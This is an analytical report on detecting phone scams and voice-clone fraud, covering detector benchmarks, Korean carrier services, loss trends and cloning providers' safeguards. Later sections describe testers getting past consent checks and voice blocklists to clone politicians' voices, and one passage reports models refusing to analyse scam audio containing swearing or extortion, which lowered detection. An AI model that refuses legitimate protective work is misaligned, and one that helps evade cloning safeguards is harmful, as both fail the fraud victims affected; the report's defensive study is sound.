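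Researchers trained three classifiers, keeping the scam calls the same while changing the honest ones. All three scored 100% when the honest calls were unrelated conversations or ordinary customer-service calls. When the honest calls branched from the same openings as the scams, the scores fell to between 65% and 68%, where guessing would give about 50%.

Language models did even worse on the full monthly sets, which contain 600 scams and 300 honest calls. None of the 16 combinations of model and input was right more than 66.7% of the time, which is what a program would get by calling everything a scam. Several did exactly that. Claude Sonnet 4 flagged no scams in June and apparently every call in July. Calling everything a scam also gives an F1 of 80% here, because it catches every scam and two thirds of its alarms are correct:

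F1 = 2 × (0.667 × 1) / (0.667 + 1) = 0.80

A developer who published only that number could make a useless detector look fairly good.

However, the test may be too hard. Ten experts each judged 100 of these items and agreed with the corrected labels only 79% of the time on average, so some of the calls are ambiguous even to specialists. Several of the models, such as GPT-4o, are also old, and newer ones might do better.

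Generated calls can be harder for a detector to classify than real ones. Shen and colleagues' models had F1 scores of 96–100% on real Chinese calls but 83–97% on generated ones, because the researchers had written honest conversations around suspicious words. Real calls from YouTube may also be easy because people probably tend to post obvious or entertaining scams. The choice of honest calls therefore matters at least as much as whether the scams are real.

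### Do speech-recognition errors matter in practice?

The Turkish experiment suggests that transcription errors matter little. Eren and colleagues gave seven language models each call's automatic transcript, then a version that a fluent speaker had corrected. The average F1 was 99.2% with the raw transcripts and 99.5% with the corrected ones. But the test included only 50 scams, so missing one changes the catch rate by two percentage points, and these scams were easy enough that a model could recognise them even with a few words lost.

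Results from *TeleAntiFraud 2.0* point the other way. Liu and colleagues ran a word-counting classifier on the original text of the calls and on automatic transcripts of the audio. With the original text, it correctly passed 96.4% of honest calls, but with the transcripts it passed only 58.0%. The share of scams it caught rose from 92.0% to 97.2%, so the main effect was that honest calls looked more like scams. (The classifier did better on the original text than in the test with paired openings, perhaps because its training calls came from more similar scenarios.)

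Liu and colleagues did not measure how many words the recogniser got wrong, and missing passages could have done as much harm as misheard words. The two experiments are still compatible, because errors may do little harm when a strong language model reads an obvious scam, but much more when a simple classifier has to separate similar calls.

Dialects and mixed speech should make scams harder to recognise, but these collections barely test that. VISHGUARD uses formal Arabic, although Hmimou and colleagues acknowledge that real scammers may speak a dialect or mix Arabic with French and English. Every dialogue in their Darija collection appears in both Latin and Arabic letters, which is useful because a classifier trained on one script might not recognise the same word in the other. The collection doesn't mark where speakers switch languages, so researchers can't easily measure whether classifiers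 make more errors at those points.

Hindi has a similar spelling problem. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) notes that everyday Hindi often includes English words, either unchanged or spelled by sound. If a recogniser writes "payment" in Latin letters in one call and in Hindi script in the next, a word-counting classifier treats the two spellings as unrelated words.

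Sending the audio straight to a model avoids transcription, but the model may refuse to process it. In the Turkish test, the average F1 fell to 96.9% with raw audio, mostly because models refused some calls that contained swearing, extortion or police impersonation. Eren and colleagues counted each refused scam as a miss. Models refused less often when given the same words as text. A safety filter that blocks offensive audio can therefore stop a detector from analysing the calls it is meant to catch.

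### Moving a detector to another language

A developer with an English detector can translate each foreign transcript into English before classifying it, or use a multilingual model that reads the original. Translation lets the developer keep using a classifier trained on plentiful English data, but it can introduce errors, such as turning the name of a local agency or payment app into something meaningless. A multilingual model avoids translation errors, though it may have had little training in the original language.

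None of these studies compares the two routes on the same calls. The Turkish result shows that general-purpose models can recognise obvious scams without translation or special training. This favours the multilingual route, at least for a language with plenty of text online. Vo and colleagues describe their results as support for "cross-language" use, but they retrained their detector on Chinese calls and gave it a speech model adapted to Chinese. Even then, its F1 was only 71%. Lee and colleagues call transfer between languages an open question.

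A fair comparison would run both routes on the same recorded calls in, say, Hindi, at one fixed threshold and with honest calls that closely resemble the scams. Researchers should also repeat the test with hand-corrected transcripts, to separate translation errors from recognition errors.

A scam detector needs local knowledge that even a perfect translation can't supply. One trained on American calls may flag demands for bail money, but the Korean kidnappers ask for the price of a broken phone screen, and Singapore's fake officials ask for gold bars. A detector must also avoid flagging legitimate calls, and millions of honest conversations mention UPI. *Inspect India Evals* (2026) tests chatbots on the same distinction by pairing legitimate questions about UPI and about Aadhaar, India's national identity system, with requests for help with fraud.

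A detector can also gain local knowledge by looking things up. The system in *LLM-Assisted Authentication and Fraud Detection* (2026) retrieves current scam examples and company policies before it judges a conversation. Its developers can update these texts without retraining the model. A bank entering a new market could add its own procedures and the names of local agencies. Ma and colleagues cite an earlier system of this kind that correctly classified about 98% of 100 synthetic calls, but this doesn't show how well it would work in an unfamiliar country.

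### New wording and new pretexts

Detectors that rely on telltale words do badly when the words change. *Combating Phone Scams with LLM-based Detection* (2024) examined several public collections and found that a small set of terms separated the scams from the legitimate calls. Classifiers trained on those collections did much worse on newly generated conversations. Scammers can also change their wording, and chatbots make that easier.

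A new pretext can be as hard for a classifier to recognise as new wording. Liu and colleagues tested a classifier that achieved an F1 of 88% on scenarios from its training data, but only 61% on unseen scenarios. Splitting a dataset at random can hide this weakness, because variations of one story end up in both the training set and the test set.

Scammers can change their wording, but they still need to get money or information from the victim. A detector that tracks the caller's demands should therefore cope with rewording better than one that counts words, and language models are better suited to tracking demands. They don't yet do it reliably, though. In the paired Chinese calls, many models flagged every call with alarming language, whether or not the caller allowed an independent check.

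### How early in a call can a detector give a warning?

A useful warning has to come before the victim pays, but an earlier warning is based on less evidence. In one scam that Shen and colleagues analysed, a fake police officer claimed to be investigating credit card fraud. The detector raised the alarm at the sixth utterance, after the caller mentioned personal information and credit card fraud. When the researchers also let the detector answer "UNCERTAIN", it raised the alarm at the tenth utterance, when the caller asked for identity card details.

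The quicker version raised more false alarms. It flagged an honest call about rebooking a flight as soon as the airline's agent mentioned a payment. On the generated calls, only 70% of alarms were correct for two of the five models, which means they flagged roughly two in five honest calls. Letting these two models answer "UNCERTAIN" raised the share of correct alarms to 83% and 85%, but lowered the share of scams they caught from 100% to 98% and 94%, respectively. When they judged the whole call at the end, 95% and 100% of their alarms were correct, but by then the victim may have paid.

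Vo and colleagues report much faster detection. Their detector analyses the audio without a transcript, in overlapping ten-second windows, and updates its score every two seconds. After ten seconds of a call, it gave a random scam a higher score than a random honest call 95% of the time, and after twenty seconds 98%.

Ten seconds is barely enough for a greeting and a claimed identity, so these scam calls must have started differently from the honest ones. Some real scams plausibly do, but a competent fake bank employee starts a call just as a real one does. In *TeleAntiFraud 2.0*, where scam and honest calls share an opening, no detector could tell them apart that early.

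Lee and colleagues measured how far ahead of a demand for money a warning came. They labelled the tactics in 35,340 scammer utterances from 5,645 synthetic Chinese calls and had several models predict what the caller would do next. They set the alarm to go off in no more than 10% of calls without a money demand. In the 40 calls where the scammer asked for information before money, the best-suited model warned at least one turn before the money demand 75% of the time. Without the tactic labels, it did so 70% of the time, a difference of only two calls.

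A fine-tuned language model gave an early warning in 93% of the 27 calls where the scammer asked for money straight away, but in only 18% of calls where the scammer asked for information first. A developer therefore can't assume that one model will suit every kind of scam. All the calls in this test were scams, so the results don't show how often these warnings would interrupt honest conversations.

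The synthetic calls also differ from documented scams in ways that affect early warning. The scammers tried to isolate the victim in only 1.4% of their utterances and told the victim to move money in another 1.4%. The synthetic calls averaged about six scammer turns, whereas the scammers in Rinteln kept a woman on the phone for more than four hours. A call that long gives software many more chances to detect the demand for secrecy, but repeated checks also add false alarms on long honest calls, as they do for voice detectors.

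## What happens when detectors run on real phone calls?

South Korean phone companies run scam detectors on millions of live calls, and two of them check for synthetic voices as well as suspicious words. The country's phone-fraud losses have roughly halved since late 2025. But police and banks introduced several other measures at about the same time, and nobody has measured how much the voice detectors contributed.

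### The systems in use

Samsung and the three big mobile carriers each offer a scam-call detector in South Korea, and Google offers one in thirteen other countries. All five analyse calls on the phone without sending the audio to a server, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Voice Phishing Surging Over Lunar New Year, Detected in Real Time* and Google's *Use Scam Detection*.

| Service | What it judges | Where it works | Company's own figures |
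|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung phone app | Words | South Korea, newer Galaxy phones | About 84% usage |
| SK Telecom, A.Dot | Words; voiceprints since March 2026 | South Korea | – |
| KT, Whowho | Words, known scammers' voices, synthetic voices | South Korea, Android phones on any carrier | 97.2% "accuracy" in late 2025 |
| LG Uplus, ixi-O | Words, known scammers' voices, synthetic voices | South Korea | 95% "accuracy" |
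| Google, Scam Detection | Words | Thirteen countries, mainly on Pixel phones | – |

Samsung's warning is on by default, and the 84% usage figure is from April 2026, according to DigitalToday's *Samsung Electronics boosts Galaxy security blocks phishing apps from installation to execution*. The warning covers only calls from unknown numbers. Samsung trained it on about 30,000 items of scam data from South Korea's police and National Forensic Service, according to The Asia Business Daily's *AI Filters Voice Phishing and Spam*. SK Telecom's service does not check calls from saved contacts or registered business numbers, and customers had to turn it on when it launched in late 2025, according to The Asia Business Daily's *A.Dot Adds AI Voice Phishing Detection Feature*.

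LG Uplus added its synthetic-voice check on 30 June 2025, after training it on about 3,000 hours of calls. The Asia Business Daily's *Catching Voice Phishing in Just 5 Seconds* explains that the software looks for unnatural pronunciation and odd frequency patterns, and needs about five seconds of speech. KT followed a month later. Its check also compares the caller's voice with recordings of known scammers, which the National Forensic Service spent about ten months preparing, according to The Asia Business Daily's *KT Commercializes Real-Time Voice Phishing Detection with Speaker Recognition*. This comparison can catch repeat offenders even when they don't use a cloned voice.

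Language coverage is narrow. Samsung and LG Uplus trained their scam detectors on data from Korean police, so they may not work well in languages other than Korean. Google's detector is available in the United States, Canada, Mexico, the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, India, Japan, Singapore and Australia. The phone must be in one of these countries and have a SIM card from one of them. Google doesn't list the languages it supports, so it is unclear whether a Russian speaker in Germany would get a warning about a scam call in Russian. Google has also extended the feature to Samsung's Galaxy S26 in the United States, according to Google's *Staying One Step Ahead*, but The Tech Outlook reports that this version launched in English only.

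Banks can check voices too, but this mainly protects against callers who impersonate customers. In a family-emergency or fake-official scam, the person speaking to the bank is usually the real customer, because the victim makes the transfer. KT used its synthetic-voice detector for this kind of customer check in 2024, at the call centre of South Korea's National Health Insurance Service.

Warnings from the victim's own phone are probably more useful to a bank. KT planned to send its alerts to K-Bank, an online bank, from April 2025 so that the bank could suspend withdrawals. SK Telecom and the Industrial Bank of Korea combined phone and bank data in a trial and stopped 26 frauds, according to The Asia Business Daily's *SKT Applies AI Voice Phishing Detection Service to A.Dot and Banks*.

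### What the companies' figures mean

KT claimed 90.3% accuracy for the first two months of its service, in early 2025. It analysed 1,528 alerts, according to The Asia Business Daily's *KT AI Voice Phishing Detection Service Prevents 16 Billion KRW in Damage*. Of these, 392 (about 26%) matched a police blacklist or involved someone posing as a prosecutor or police officer. If "accuracy" means the share of alerts that were right, KT must have counted nearly 1,000 others as scams based on other evidence. The true share could be anywhere between 26% and 90%.

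KT admitted to some false alarms on ordinary calls about bills and payments. The trade publication Commsrisk complains in *False Positives for Voice Phishing AI on Korean Phones* that the company did not say how often they happened. The accuracy figure also gives no information about scams the software missed.

The companies' estimates of money saved are even weaker. KT multiplied its 392 confirmed calls by the average loss in a Korean phone fraud, about 41 million won, to get 16 billion won. This assumes that everyone called would have paid, but in Hamburg only 29 of the 510 shock calls recorded in 2024 succeeded.

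In the first month of its synthetic-voice check, LG Uplus flagged over 5,500 calls and estimated that it had prevented losses of 290 billion won, according to GSMA's *Real-time on-device vishing detection and anti-deepvoice protection*, a case study from the mobile industry's trade body. That estimate can't be right, because the whole country had been losing about 107 billion won a month in the first half of 2025, and a single carrier could not have prevented nearly three times as much. The estimate is almost exactly 5,500 times the average loss per case in 2025, so LG Uplus seems to have counted every flagged call as a fraud that would have succeeded. Some of the flagged calls may also have come from honest businesses that use synthetic voices for reminders.

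GSMA's *Real-time On-device Vishing Detection and Anti-DeepVoice Protection* (2025) gives an accuracy figure of 95%, but this figure also comes from LG Uplus, and there are no separate rates for missed scams and false alarms.

### Why most alarms could be wrong

KT says its software prevented 3,000 scams in more than 46.8 million calls in 2025, or about 64 per million calls, according to *Samsung Electronics, 3 mobile carriers detect voice phishing in real time* (Kim, 2026). This rate helps show how rare scam calls are, though it leaves out scams that KT missed. It also includes scams by ordinary human callers, so calls with a cloned voice may well be rarer.

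Suppose, generously, that 100 calls in a million use a cloned voice, and that a detector misses 5% of cloned voices and wrongly flags 5% of real ones. In a million calls, it would catch 95 clones and raise about 50,000 false alarms, so roughly one alarm in 530 would be correct. Someone who gets five calls a day would have a false alarm about every four days and a call from a cloned voice less than once every five years, on average.

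If p is the share of calls that use a clone, s the share of clones that the detector catches and f its false-alarm rate, then

correct alarms / false alarms = (p × s) / ((1 − p) × f)

An operator can improve this ratio by setting a stricter threshold, which usually cuts f by much more than it cuts s, or by checking only the riskier calls, which raises p.

The table shows both, using invented but plausible rates. The stricter threshold catches 70% of clones and flags 0.1% of genuine voices. A fifth of honest calls come from unknown numbers, as do 95 of the 100 cloned calls. The person called transfers money to a new recipient after 20 of those 95 cloned calls and, by coincidence, after 1% of the honest calls from unknown numbers.

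| Calls checked | Threshold | Clones caught | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Ordinary | 95 | 50,000 | 1 in 530 |
| All | Stricter | 70 | 1,000 | 1 in 15 |
| Unknown numbers | Ordinary | 90 | 10,000 | 1 in 112 |
| Unknown number, then a transfer | Ordinary | 19 | 100 | 1 in 6 |
| Unknown number, then a transfer | Stricter | 14 | 2 | 7 in 8 |

Waiting until someone tries to transfer money helps most, and most of the cloned voices this misses did no financial harm. But it would not help a grandmother who hands cash to a courier, unless the bank also treats a large withdrawal as a warning sign. Skipping known numbers would also miss some scams, because some scammers fake a relative's number, as in the call Sharon Brightwell received.

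South Korean banks face the same problem with transactions. In 2025, software at the five largest banks flagged 1.11 million transactions as possible phone fraud, according to The Korea Times' *Voice phishing cases detected by major banks double in 2025* (2026). The banks took temporary measures against 157,000 of them and confirmed 8,760 as fraud, or one in 127 of the flagged transactions and one in 18 of those they acted on. Most customers can put up with a short delay to a payment, so false alarms are more acceptable from a bank than from an app that interrupts conversations.

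### How far South Korea's losses have fallen

South Korea lost about 1.26 trillion won (roughly $920 million) to voice phishing in 2025, up from 854.5 billion won in 2024. The 2025 total includes 986.7 billion won lost from January to September, according to The Financial News' *Voice Phishing Losses Near 1 Trillion Won* (2025). The other 271 billion won was lost from October to December, a figure calculated by subtracting the four-month total in The Asia Business Daily's *Police Take Strict Action Against Livelihood Crimes* from the seven-month total in DigitalToday's *Whole of government voice phishing response cuts cases losses*.

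The number of cases rose until September 2025. In October it was 32.8% lower than a year earlier, according to The Korea Times' *Voice phishing crimes drop 40% thanks to tougher measures* (2026), and the decline then got steeper. 이 (2026) reports in *정부 '초국가범죄' 대응 1년···보이스피싱 피해액 57.5%↓* that losses were down by 48% in the first four months of 2026 and by 57.5% in the first nine.

Losses might have fallen somewhat anyway, since 2025 was an unusually bad year. But the 361.4 billion won lost from January to July 2026 is a rate of about 620 billion won a year, which is also well below the totals for 2021 and 2024.

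### What could have caused the fall

Most of the main measures started between June and December 2025:

| Measure | Start | Reported scale |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic-voice checks by LG Uplus and KT | June and July 2025 | Company estimates only |
| Special police crackdown | September 2025 | 26,130 suspects caught in five months |
| Data sharing, mostly by banks | October 2025 | 7,009 accounts suspended by July 2026 |
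| Blocking of numbers within 10 minutes | Trial from 30 October 2025 | 115,088 numbers by September 2026 |
| Call warnings as a standard feature | December 2025 | About 84% usage on Samsung phones |
| Phone companies join the data sharing | August 2026 | About 100 items at first |

Arrests abroad best fit the timing of the decline. Many of the gangs work from South-East Asia, and in October 2025 South Korea brought home a large group of suspects from Cambodia. The Asia Business Daily's *Police* reports that a month later the head of police investigations, Sungjoo Park, said the decline had begun after this mass repatriation. Park also accepted that scam calls from abroad had become less common because the people preparing them were "in a lull". Fewer calls would reduce losses even if the detectors stayed the same.

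A lull after one set of arrests would probably not last a year, but the police kept making arrests. They caught 391 suspects in South-East Asia in the first four months of 2026, about three times as many as a year earlier. Within South Korea, they caught 46% more suspects during the special crackdown than in the same months of the previous year, according to The Financial News' *Massive crackdown on phishing crimes over five months* (2026).

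Faster blocking of phone numbers probably helped too. Money Today's *Voice phishing incidents decline for 10th consecutive month…Losses down by 43%* (2026) reports that suspending a scammer's number now takes less than ten minutes, down from two to three days. Since January 2026, KT has used AI to pick out suspect numbers for police to block. DigitalToday reports that phishing complaints fell by 25%, from 10,496 in the six weeks before this began to 7,843 in the six weeks after. But cases were already falling across the country, and the comparison has no control group.

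Police have also cracked down on relay devices, which make calls from abroad appear to come from ordinary Korean mobile numbers. Police credit this crackdown and AI screening of phone numbers for the lower losses, according to 이데일리's *AI로 의심 번호 거르고 변작기 단속했더니…피싱 피해 `절반`* (2026). Neither measure depends on how the caller sounds.

It is easier to put an upper limit on the effect of data sharing. South Korea's financial regulator credits its sharing platform with preventing losses of 66.36 billion won between October 2025 and July 2026. Total losses over that period were 481 billion won lower than a year earlier, so the platform accounts for at most 14% of the fall, even if the regulator's estimate is correct. Nearly all of the prevented losses were attributed to data held by banks. Phone companies started contributing data only in August 2026, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Voice Phishing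 Information Sharing Blocks 66.3 Billion Won in Damages*, so their data can't explain the earlier decline.

Call warnings became a standard feature two months after cases began to fall, though they may have contributed to the decline since then. LG Uplus and KT introduced synthetic-voice checks while cases were still rising. This doesn't show that the checks failed, because relatively few people may have had them at first.

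The mix of scams also limits how much voice detection could have reduced losses. In January and February 2025, scammers posing as public or financial institutions took more than 70% of the money lost, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Crime Takes No Holidays*. A cloned voice adds little to most such calls. If that share held all year and fake officials mostly used their own voices, a detector that stopped all the remaining scams would have cut losses by less than 30%, about half of the actual fall.

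KT's published totals do not separate alerts triggered by a caller's words from alerts triggered by a synthetic voice. LG Uplus counts the voices it flagged, but not how many belonged to scammers. To isolate the effect of voice detection, a carrier would have to give it to some randomly chosen customers, leave the word-based warnings on for everyone, and compare losses between the two groups.

Some gangs may have switched to frauds that police count separately, such as romance scams and fake investment groups. Police were still reporting a rise in these frauds in February 2026. Losses from them then fell by 32.5% between April and May, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Police Take Action*, but one month is too short to show a trend.

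### Privacy and recording

People can dislike a detector even when they know their calls stay on the phone. Park, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *I know my data doesn’t leave my phone*, gave 30 people a prototype that transcribed calls and looked for scams. The prototype had little effect on their satisfaction with their phones, but some said in interviews that they felt as if they were "being wiretapped".

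Some countries require everyone on a call to consent to being recorded. Google's feature stores no audio or transcript, but it beeps at the start of a call and every few minutes to tell the other person it is on. It is off by default and never runs on calls with saved contacts. KT's users have to install a separate call-recording app, and the company needed approval from South Korea's privacy regulator before it could match callers' voices against those of scammers.

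When a phone company shares an alert with a bank, some information leaves the phone even if the audio stays there. Under rules that took effect in August 2026, South Korean banks, phone companies and police can share account details, transaction histories and phone numbers linked to suspected scams without the person's consent, according to the Financial Services Commission's *Anti-Vishing Information Sharing via ASAP Available for Financial, Telecom and Investigation Data* (2026). A false alarm could therefore lead them to share an honest customer's details.

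### Do warnings come in time, and do people listen?

Most conversations are long enough to provide the five seconds of speech that LG Uplus's detector needs. But the crying in the Korean kidnapping calls may end before the detector has enough audio. Word-based detectors usually need even more time. A bank has more time because it can hold a payment after the call ends. Samsung also planned to warn people when they open an app they installed within hours of a suspicious call.

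On its blog, Google describes how Majik B., an IT professional in California, stayed on the line with a fake bank employee until a warning appeared on the screen. He hung up and checked his bank's app, which showed no fraudulent charge. Companies choose successes for their blogs, but the case shows that a warning can work even on someone who finds the caller convincing.

Other victims don't even believe the police. In November 2026, officers from Gwanak in Seoul, working with four other police stations, traced three victims who refused to believe they were being scammed or would not open the door. The officers eventually persuaded them, preventing losses of about 150 million won, according to 서울신문's *경찰 와도 문 안 열던 보이스피싱 피해자들…직접 찾아가 1억 5000만원 피해 막았다* (2026). A phone pop-up would probably have influenced them less than an officer at the door.

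Malicious apps make this worse by redirecting victims' calls to the scammers. LG유플러스's *서울경찰청과 공조해 보이스피싱 피해 막았다* (2025) describes a customer in Seoul whose infected phone connected them to the gang whenever they dialled the police or prosecutors. When police and LG Uplus staff visited in February 2025, the customer was about to send a large sum and took the visitors for the scammers. Anyone who suspects such an app is safer calling back from a different phone.

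Samsung's usage figure counts people who leave the warnings on, so it doesn't measure how many hang up when one appears. Frequent false alarms would presumably lead people to dismiss the warnings. SK Telecom has tried to avoid relying on the victim alone. Since April 2026, it has let customers register up to ten relatives or friends, who get a message when the software suspects a scam during a call, according to DigitalToday's *SKT adds family care feature to adot phone*. A son who gets that message can ring his mother's neighbour or her bank while the scammer is still talking to her. But a false alarm would also worry up to ten relatives or friends.

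## What can makers of voice-cloning tools do, and what has been shown to work?

The maker of a voice-cloning tool can refuse to create a clone, whereas a phone company can act only once a scam call has begun. The most promising safeguard requires the owner of the voice to read a random sentence aloud, then compares that reading with the sample submitted for cloning. Many products don't use it, and some use it only for their best clones. There seem to be no published figures on whether any safeguard has reduced fraud. The evidence comes mostly from testers who tried to misuse a product and counted how often they succeeded.

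### Names, emails and payment cards

A provider can check who its customers are before letting them clone a voice. Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* summarises a March 2025 test of Descript, ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT, Resemble AI and Speechify. Most of these companies asked customers for little more than a name and an email address, according to Gradient Flow's *The Rise of Voice Cloning*.

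Speechify apparently still asked for no more than that in 2026. The Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (2026), prepared by law students at the University of California, Los Angeles, alleges that anyone can open a Speechify account under an invented name. The complaint is an advocacy document, but a regulator could easily repeat the test.

ElevenLabs has tightened its rules since its early days. After people used its tool to imitate celebrities, the company considered asking for payment details or full identification and checking every cloning request by hand, according to Tech Newsday's *ElevenLabs announces safeguards to curb usage of voices for abuse*. ElevenLabs' *Safety* says the company now vets customers when they sign up, but doesn't explain how. Cloning also requires a paid plan, starting at $6 a month, according to a buyer's guide from the software company Fora Soft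 (2026).

A $6 fee won't deter a gang that takes $12,500 from the average victim. Requiring payment is useful mainly because it can link an account to a person, but only if the card belongs to whoever is using the account. An identity document makes a stronger link. These requirements also shut out honest users who have no card, or whose country's documents the provider can't verify.

Some large companies have limited access instead. OpenAI announced its cloning system, Voice Engine, in March 2024 but gave it only to a small group of partners. Microsoft has made customers apply for its custom-voice service and supply a recorded statement from the speaker. Such vetting probably stops most casual misuse, but it may also deny access to small developers.

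### Does the owner of the voice agree?

A ticked box is the weakest proof of consent. Axios' *AI voice-cloning scams* (2025) reports that four of the six products in the 2025 test relied on one, and that the testers easily cloned voices with those four from publicly available audio. The table combines NBC Miami's description of each product's check with an earlier test, Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Attack of the Voice Clones* (2024), in which researchers tried to make each tool produce five false statements in the voices of eight politicians.

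| Product | Consent check, March 2025 | Convincing fakes of politicians, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Descript | Recorded consent statement | 34 of 40 |
| ElevenLabs | Ticked box | 14 of 40 |
| Lovo | Ticked box | – |
| PlayHT | Ticked box | 40 of 40 |
| Resemble AI | Recording made on the spot | – |
| Speechify | Ticked box | 40 of 40 |

NBC counts five products with weak safeguards rather than four because the testers also easily got past Resemble AI's check. Only Descript's statement was somewhat effective. Proof News' *AI Tools Make It Easy to Clone Someone’s Voice Without Consent* explains that Descript transcribes the reading to check that it matches the script. Even so, the 2024 researchers got past the statement. Descript blocked none of their attempts, and the six that failed did so because the voice was unconvincing.

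By 2026, Speechify had added a script for users to read aloud, but it didn't check that they had read it. In the Consumer Federation of America's test, Speechify accepted a recording with different words. An unchecked script may be worse than none, because customers and regulators may think someone has confirmed consent.

A stronger check has to establish that the right person said the right words just now. *Alania-2*, the Turkish cloning system, requires this for its "professional" clones, which need one to five minutes of speech:

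1. The service picks a sentence at random from about three million combinations and shows it in the browser. The sentence expires after 15 minutes.
2. The speaker reads it aloud, and a speech recogniser confirms the words.
3. A speaker encoder compares the reading with the uploaded recordings. If the similarity is below 0.45, the service refuses to make the clone.

In a test on 13 people, this threshold rejected 0.5% of genuine readings and accepted 0.45% of pairs of recordings from different people. The second figure is based on 2,460 pairs, but the first is based on only 84, so a single rejection would be 1.2%. The 0.5% must therefore be an estimate that falls between zero and one rejections. If no genuine reading was rejected, the true rate could still be about 3.5%. A speaker's brother would also be accepted more often than a random stranger.

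Those figures cover human impostors and don't measure how well the check distinguishes a live person from synthetic speech. The developers have closed one gap by making their service refuse to speak any sentence currently in use for a check. They tested the system themselves and sell access to it, so an independent test would be stronger evidence.

A bigger weakness is that the check doesn't cover "instant" clones, which need only a few seconds of audio and for which Alania-2 relies on the user's word. According to Fora Soft, ElevenLabs also requires a timed live reading only for its professional clones, which need about 30 minutes of audio. For instant clones, users only have to confirm that they have the right to copy the voice. This probably explains why Consumer Reports' testers only had to tick a box at a company that already had a live check.

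Companies reserve the live check for their closest copies, but scammers usually have short samples and may not need a close copy. In tests with four speakers, Alania-2's professional clones had an average similarity score of 0.77, and its instant clones 0.65. A parent who can mistake a stranger's crying for a daughter's would hardly notice that difference. Alania-2's developers plan to add a live check for instant clones too. *HeyGen Voice* (2026) reports that HeyGen, a video company, already requires verified consent from the person whose voice it clones and lets that person have the voice removed.

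### Live checks in other languages, and for people losing their voice

ElevenLabs shows its verification text in the language that the user selects for the recordings, according to Plushcap. But a check in a given language is only as good as the speech recogniser for it. The recogniser in the *ZONOS3-Mini* tests got 29% of words wrong in genuine Hebrew recordings. If a service demanded that a recogniser like this get every word of a five-word sentence right, only about 18% of honest readings would pass:

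(1 − 0.29)⁵ ≈ 0.18

In Finnish, with a word error rate of 12.9%, half would pass. Accepting an approximate match would fix this and weaken security only slightly, because two sentences drawn from millions of combinations rarely resemble each other closely.

Honest users also fail verification for other reasons. In *What can I do if I failed to verify my Professional Voice*, ElevenLabs advises users to speak in a style similar to the uploaded audio and to make the microphone sound similar. Someone who uses up all the attempts has to wait 24 hours or contact support.

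For people with motor neurone disease (ALS), that advice may be impossible to follow. Their best recordings often date from before the illness, and by the time they need the clone they may speak differently or not at all. A live check would then reject the person whose voice it is meant to protect. ElevenLabs also forbids customers from making a professional clone of anyone else, even with permission, so a daughter can't make one for her father on her own account.

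Providers usually get round this problem by having a person decide. Tessl's developer documentation, *PVC Verification*, describes manual verification with supporting documents. ElevenLabs also has a programme that aims to give voices to a million people with permanent speech loss, and patients and clinicians can apply directly. A provider that offers such a route has to staff it well enough to serve patients promptly and keep impostors out.

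### Blocking famous voices

A provider can keep a list of voices that nobody may clone. Software turns each uploaded sample into a speaker embedding, compares it with the embeddings on the list, and refuses the request if any match is too close. ElevenLabs calls these "no-go voices", and by 2025 its list covered hundreds of public figures, according to Biometric Update.

In the 2024 politician test, such a list protected some politicians' voices but not others. ElevenLabs blocked all 25 attempts to imitate the three American and two British politicians, but none of the 15 attempts to imitate Emmanuel Macron, Ursula von der Leyen and Thierry Breton, 14 of which produced convincing fakes. None of the other five tools fully blocked any politician's voice. Even for Americans, ElevenLabs' block wasn't completely reliable. 404 Media's *ElevenLabs Block on Cloning Biden's Voice Easily Bypassed*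 reports that journalists cloned Joe Biden's voice after the company had introduced its policy.

The gap between US and EU politicians probably had little to do with language. A speaker encoder can recognise Macron in French or English, but only if someone has added him to the list. The EU's 27 national governments have several hundred ministers, and a company in New York might not think to add Italy's defence minister until after someone has cloned his voice.

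Adding names has a cost. At Alania-2's threshold, 0.45% of pairs of different people count as a match. With 500 voices on the list, and treating the comparisons as independent, the share of honest users who would match at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.0045)⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 90%

The provider would need a false-match rate of about 0.002% for each name to wrongly block only 1% of users. A threshold that strict would miss more voice samples from the people it is meant to protect. A politician who loses the ability to speak would need an exception to clone their own voice.

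Lists of blocked voices are relevant mainly to scams that impersonate public figures, such as the one in which a caller posed as Guido Crosetto, and to fake celebrity endorsements. They don't help with family-emergency scams, because the voice of someone's grandson won't be on the list.

### Screening the text

A text-to-speech provider can check text before turning it into audio, and refuse obvious scams. ElevenLabs says it looks for violations using AI classifiers, human reviewers and its own investigations, but it doesn't publish what share of them it catches.

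Tests of other companies are discouraging. Speechify accepted several well-known scam texts from the Consumer Federation of America's testers, including a grandchild's plea for bail money, and read them in cloned voices. In 2024, Invideo AI at first refused to produce a false bomb threat at polling stations in the voices of two of the eight politicians, but the researchers later got those clips too.

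Even a careful provider has less information than the scam-script detectors that work on whole calls. It may receive only a single sentence about an accident, with no reply from a victim and no demand for money. A novelist, a film dubber or a bank's fraud trainer could submit the same sentence. The Korean kidnapping calls rely mostly on crying, which leaves hardly any text to screen. Voice conversion needs no text at all, though a provider could transcribe the incoming speech.

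ElevenLabs' newest model generates speech in more than 90 languages, but researchers have published results for scam-script detectors in only a handful. A filter that catches a scam script in English may well miss the same script in Khmer.

False alarms are also more serious here than in most content moderation. Someone who speaks through a synthetic voice may urgently need to say that they have had an accident and need money. A provider could reduce the harm by considering other signals along with the text. The same sentence is more suspicious from a day-old account with an unverified clone than from a patient who has used the same verified voice for a year.

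### How an audio watermark works

An audio watermark doesn't stop anyone from making a clone, but it can let software recognise the result. In a typical design, developers train two neural networks together. The first takes a piece of speech, x, and a message, m, made of ones and zeros, and computes a faint extra signal, δ. The tool then outputs the sum:

y = x + δ(x, m)

The second network estimates each bit of the message from y. During training, the developers penalise the networks if δ becomes audible or if the second network misreads any bit. They also filter y, compress it or add noise to it before the second network reads it, so that the networks learn to put the message where it is likely to survive such changes.

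Suppose that every clip from one provider carries the same 32-bit message. On unmarked speech, each of the 32 readings should agree with that message half the time, like a coin toss. If the software reports a watermark when at least 28 bits agree, the chance of a false match is the number of ways to get 28, 29, 30, 31 or 32 bits right, divided by the number of possible readings:

(35,960 + 4,960 + 496 + 32 + 1) / 2³² = 41,449 / 4,294,967,296 ≈ 1 in 104,000

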